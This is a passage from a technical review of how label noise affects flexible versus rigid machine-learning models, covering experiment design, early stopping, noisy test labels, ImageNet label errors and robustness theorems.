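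The type of noise cannot explain everything, because Rahman and colleagues found large differences between models under the same procedure. They also chose wrong answers by how often the model gave them. If their check sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong, that answer could easily have been the most common "wrong" one. Zhu and Kang found this kind of contamination.

None of these reward studies isolates model size. The five models in the database experiment differ in design and pretraining as well as size, and so do the Qwen and Llama models. Yang and colleagues come closest, with two sizes of Qwen3 trained at 50% noise. When the wrong answers used in training were ones the model itself gave, training raised average accuracy by 10.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 11.0 points for the 8-billion one. When the model never gave those answers, the gains were 11.3 and 17.3 points.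 Compared with errors the model never made, errors it could reproduce therefore reduced the gain more for the larger model. But without versions trained on correct answers, we can't tell how much the noise lowered either model's accuracy.

A fixed check can also become noisier as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a check that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If larger models are also stronger, the same check may give them a higher noise rate, and comparing models of different sizes would then mix the effect of flexibility with the effect of more noise.

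## Which experiments can show a trade-off

Suppose a flexible model and a rigid one train on the same data, first with correct labels and then with 30% of the labels wrong. The test labels are correct both times.

| Model | Error after training on correct labels | Error after training with 30% wrong labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Rigid | 15% | 22% | 7 points |

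The flexible model loses more than twice as much accuracy to noise as the rigid model, but it is more accurate at both noise levels, so its steeper decline is no reason to prefer the rigid model. If both errors kept rising at their current rates, the rigid model would become more accurate at a noise rate of 37.5%, but only a measurement there could confirm this.

Researchers sometimes choose the better model by comparing how much each one's score drops. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple models are safer when conditions change over time. One example uses 68,546 hospital stays to predict deaths in intensive care. A neural network and a logistic regression with nine expert-chosen inputs were trained on data from the earliest period, then tested on two later periods and scored by AUC.

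| Period | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.760 | 0.739 |

Lukas judges the simple model better because its score changed less, although the network scored higher in every period. The network's 0.954 is also a training score, so ordinary overfitting may account for much of the fall. The ranking did reverse in the same paper's loan data, where a transformer had the highest score in the training period but scored 0.681 in the last period, when a simple regression scored at least 0.694.

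To test the classical claim, an experimenter has to find the best level of flexibility at several noise rates and see whether that level falls as noise increases.

### A design that could show it

The experimenter should vary flexibility, noise rate and sample size together within one family of models, such as ResNets of different widths. Six widths, five noise rates and four sample sizes make 120 combinations. If more flexible models do cope worse with noise, the best width will fall as noise rises at a fixed sample size, and rise again as the sample grows. The range of widths must include the best one. If the widest network tested performs best at every noise rate, the best width may still be changing beyond that range.

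Each of the 120 combinations also needs its own regularisation and stopping time. Otherwise the experiment measures how well the shared settings suit each width.

Repeated runs matter because networks of neighbouring widths often differ in accuracy by less than a percentage point. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two widths has a standard error of 0.4 points with three runs per width and 0.13 with 30. With five penalties and ten repeats, the whole design takes 6,000 training runs, which helps explain why few researchers attempt it. Comparing stopping times adds no runs, because the experimenter can save copies of each network as it trains.

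Semenova and colleagues ran the closest experiment with single decision trees. They varied the label noise within one model family, tuned depth by cross-validation on data that an analyst would have, and found that cross-validation chose shallower trees as the noise rose. But they tracked the chosen depth, which is not always the depth that best predicts correct labels.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) comes close to the full design for neural networks. Its training set has 2,800 images of cats and 2,800 of dogs, all correctly labelled, plus 1,400 of cars, each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained several kinds of network with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per image, averaged about 30 runs for each, and measured error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

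In the smaller or shallower networks, test error eventually rose as they were trained longer and fitted the cars. In the larger, deeper networks it hardly rose, and it was lowest after the network had fitted every random label. Whether one kind of flexibility (longer training) does harm can therefore depend on another (size and depth), and an experiment on a single network could not show this.

The cars look unlike the test images, so their labels might be unusually harmless. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the cars, and the pattern was the same. They also varied the training-set size and the share of random labels. They chose each network's best stopping time from its error on the correctly labelled test images, which nobody has in practice. Early stopping could not have done better with any other choice of stopping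 time, which strengthens the finding that it is unnecessary for large networks. For small networks, the results may overstate how much early stopping would help in practice.

### Tuning on the labels one has

Many experiments tune their models on correct labels that a practitioner would not have. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that many studies of label noise on CIFAR-10 use 10,000 correctly labelled images for tuning. This may make flexible models look better than they would in practice, because they often depend more on stopping training at the right moment.

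Noisy held-out labels are often good enough for deciding when to stop training. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) trained networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, stopping when accuracy on held-out data had not improved for ten passes through the training data. On MNIST with symmetric noise and the usual loss, final accuracy on correct labels was 88.4% when the held-out labels were noisy, 88.3% when they were correct, and 34.2% without early stopping. Across all settings, noisy held-out labels did as well as correct ones 93% of the time. However, this figure counts any overlap between uncertainty intervals as equal performance, and the intervals come from only three runs.

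Their results also show why the stopping rule needs tuning. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, where some wrong labels are more likely than others, all six losses gave better results without early stopping, even when the held-out labels were correct, so the rule had probably stopped training too soon.

Holding out data for validation also leaves fewer examples for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) avoids this by tracking how much a network's predictions on its training set change during training. The changes are usually smallest just before the network starts to fit many wrong labels, so the method stops training at that point.

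### When the test labels are wrong too

Noisy labels are less suitable for the final score because they shrink the measured differences between models. The formula that Boner and colleagues applied to noisy training labels also holds for test labels. With two classes and symmetric noise at rate η, a model with true error e has a measured error of η + (1 − 2η)e, so the measured difference between two models is their true difference multiplied by 1 − 2η. The table applies the formula to the two invented models, with 30% of the test labels wrong.

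| Model and training labels | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, correct labels | 5% | 32% |
| Rigid, correct labels | 15% | 36% |
| Flexible, 30% wrong | 20% | 38% |
| Rigid, 30% wrong | 22% | 38.8% |

After training on noisy data, the flexible model's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. If each model were tested on its own random set of examples, the lead would reach twice its standard error at about 3,300 examples per model with correct labels and about 30,000 with noisy ones.

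Noisy test labels can also create the appearance of a trade-off. Suppose an experimenter adds the same noise to the training and test labels, and the training noise does no harm. The flexible model's true error stays at 5% and the rigid model's at 15%, but their measured errors rise to 32% and 36%. The flexible model appears to lose 27 points of accuracy and the rigid one 21, only because the more accurate model has more correct answers that noisy test labels can mark as wrong.

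According to Toner and Storkey, symmetric label noise at rate η multiplies the differences between models by 1 − cη/(c − 1), where c is the number of classes. With ten classes, 30% noise shrinks the differences to two thirds of their size. Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of any set of models as long as this factor is positive. Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of label noise preserves the ranking for every dataset and every set of models.

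In one of their examples, 42% of the labels were changed to a particular other class, and they scored decision trees of increasing depth on equally noisy validation labels. On correct labels, the accuracy of the top-scoring depth was 18% below the highest accuracy of any depth. For a neural network trained on the same data, accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on correct labels peaked at almost the same time. Scores on noisy labels can therefore be reliable for one family of models and badly misleading for another, and an experimenter without correct labels cannot easily tell which case applies.

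### Corrected labels that reverse a ranking

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid reviewers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. In ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. Most reviewers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these, and the researchers scored 34 existing networks on only those images.

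| Network | Agreement with the original, wrong labels | Accuracy on the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 9.7% | 63.7% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

NASNet-Large, one of the largest networks, ranks first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 moves from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, and that smaller networks may be more useful where labels are poor. But performance on the corrected labels does not simply improve as networks get smaller, since SqueezeNet is much smaller than ResNet-18 and does worse than NASNet-Large on them.

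Correcting the labels left the rankings over the whole test set largely unchanged, because the 1,428 mislabelled images are only 2.9% of those with an agreed label. Northcutt and colleagues simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images, and report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 once the mislabelled share reaches 9%.

That threshold is hard to reconcile with the table. If corrected images make up 9% of the total, ResNet-18's lead of 8.7 points on them adds only 0.8 points to its overall score, so the two networks would be level only if ResNet-50 led by less than a point on all the other images. The standard versions differ by about 6 points on ImageNet. With a gap of that size on the other images, the networks would be level when corrected images made up around 40% of the total.

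The way the researchers found the errors may also have affected the ranking. The algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions both to flag images and to propose new labels, which could favour networks that make similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19 on images with corrected labels, but there were only 18 of them. VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got seven.

All the networks were trained on the original data, so the noise in their training labels did not vary and the comparison does not test whether noisier training data favour smaller networks. Northcutt and colleagues leave open whether the larger networks had fitted errors in the training labels, whether their designers had tuned them to errors in the test labels, or whether they were more sensitive to the change of labels.

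### Designs that confuse flexibility with something else

Experiments that compare families of models vary much more than flexibility. *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues) compares 18 kinds of classifier, including naive Bayes, a random forest and a three-nearest-neighbour method. It adds random noise to the test inputs and measures how well each model's predictions agree with its own predictions on the original inputs. This measure suits the paper's aim of grouping models by behaviour, but a model that repeats the same wrong answers would get a perfect score. A forest also averages many trees while a nearest-neighbour method averages a few labels, so a difference between their scores need not come from flexibility.

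An experiment at one noise level, such as the sepsis experiment with decision trees, cannot show that the best level of flexibility depends on the noise. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues vary the share of test examples that receive noise but not the strength of that noise, so their experiment has a similar limitation.

Large models that haven't been tuned make flexibility look more harmful than it is. In the linear theory of the final ascent, very wide networks do worse under a fixed penalty but not under one that grows with width. Liu and Lu likewise found that the size at which extra width stops doing harm depends on the strength of regularisation. An experimenter who tunes a small network carefully and then reuses its settings for a large one may blame the network's size for poor performance caused by the settings.

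If label errors change on every pass through the data, a flexible model has no fixed errors to memorise, so flexibility looks better than it is. When noise flips 20% of two-class labels afresh each time, the average loss is the same as if every example had a target of 80% for the right class and 20% for the other. Training on such softened targets is a form of regularisation called label smoothing. The experiment should therefore draw the errors once and keep them fixed. It should also check that the labels are actually wrong, since one set of supposedly wrong answers for language models turned out to include correct ones.

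A study that uses only uniformly random label errors can exaggerate one kind of harm and miss another. Paleka and Sanyal found that random errors made networks easier to attack than human labelling errors did at the same rate. On the full CIFAR-10 training set at 40% noise, mislabelling examples as similar classes produced a final ascent, but random errors did not. An experiment therefore needs at least one set of natural errors with known correct labels.

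Weak attacks make networks look more robust than they are, and the error can be larger for one network than for another. Suppose, as another invented example, that a small and a large network both have 90% standard accuracy and 50% true robust accuracy. Each network then classifies 40% of the images correctly but can be fooled on them by a strong enough attack. If the experimenter's attack fools the small network on 95% of these images but the large one on only 80%, the measured robust accuracies are 52% and 58%, and the large network seems more robust only because its weaknesses are harder to find.

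Experimenters can reduce the risk of overstating a model's robustness by running several kinds of attack, adapting them to each model, and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail. Paleka and Sanyal used only projected gradient descent, so their comparison of random and human errors still needs checking under other attacks. Tests can also understate robustness, because some perturbed images no longer show their original class.

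In a simulation, Lukas treats adding spurious features to a model as increasing its capacity. These features are inputs whose link to the label changes between the training data and the shifted test data. Robustness is the lower of the model's accuracies on the two datasets. When the stable signal is weak, robustness falls as the number of spurious features grows, and Lukas presents this as a trade-off between robustness and capacity.

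Each extra input gives a model both another weight to adjust and misleading information, and a very rigid model that relied on the same inputs would fail in the same way. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give every model identical inputs and vary only its width or penalty. The experimenter could also test adding the same number of inputs that have no link to the label. If robustness fell only with the misleading inputs, the extra weights could not be the cause.

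### What theorems can settle

Many theorems about robustness give a single example, which can be enough to refute a universal claim. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which every classifier must give up accuracy to withstand attack, so such a trade-off is possible. Yang and colleagues proved that the trade-off is avoidable whenever the classes are far enough apart, because a classifier that is both robust and accurate then exists. Neither theorem establishes what a network will learn from a particular set of photographs, since real photographs may not resemble the constructed task and training may never find the classifier that exists.

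Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that fitting random labels need not reduce accuracy. They study kernel regression in many dimensions, where some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁², which learns the rule, and a remainder of strength μ⋆², which lets the model fit individual labels. Their formulas imply that a model that fits every training label makes the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression on the linear part with a penalty of μ⋆²/μ₁².

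If that ratio is too small, the final model has too little regularisation, and stopping early gives a lower error. If it is too large, error falls throughout training but ends higher than necessary. At one value in between, the fully trained model has the lowest error of any kernel and any stopping time in the theory. This refutes the claim that fitting noise must eventually do harm. It doesn't explain the results with cats and dogs, because deep networks learn their own features. The paper also leaves open how training would arrive at such a favourable ratio.

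Theorems that cover every interpolating model can support firmer predictions, but only if their conditions hold for the data. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether their law of adversarial risk could explain an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10. If the images vary in k dimensions, the law implies that multiplying the noise rate by 4ᵏ would let an attacker do the same damage with perturbations a quarter of the size. In the experiment, raising the noise rate from 10% to 70% had about that effect, so 4ᵏ would have to be about 7 and k about 1.4. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary in far more than two dimensions, so the law cannot account for the result.

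A theorem specific to neural networks might guarantee fragility with fewer noisy examples. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number needed grows only as a power of the number of hidden units and input dimensions. A proof would bring the theory much closer to covering training sets of realistic size.
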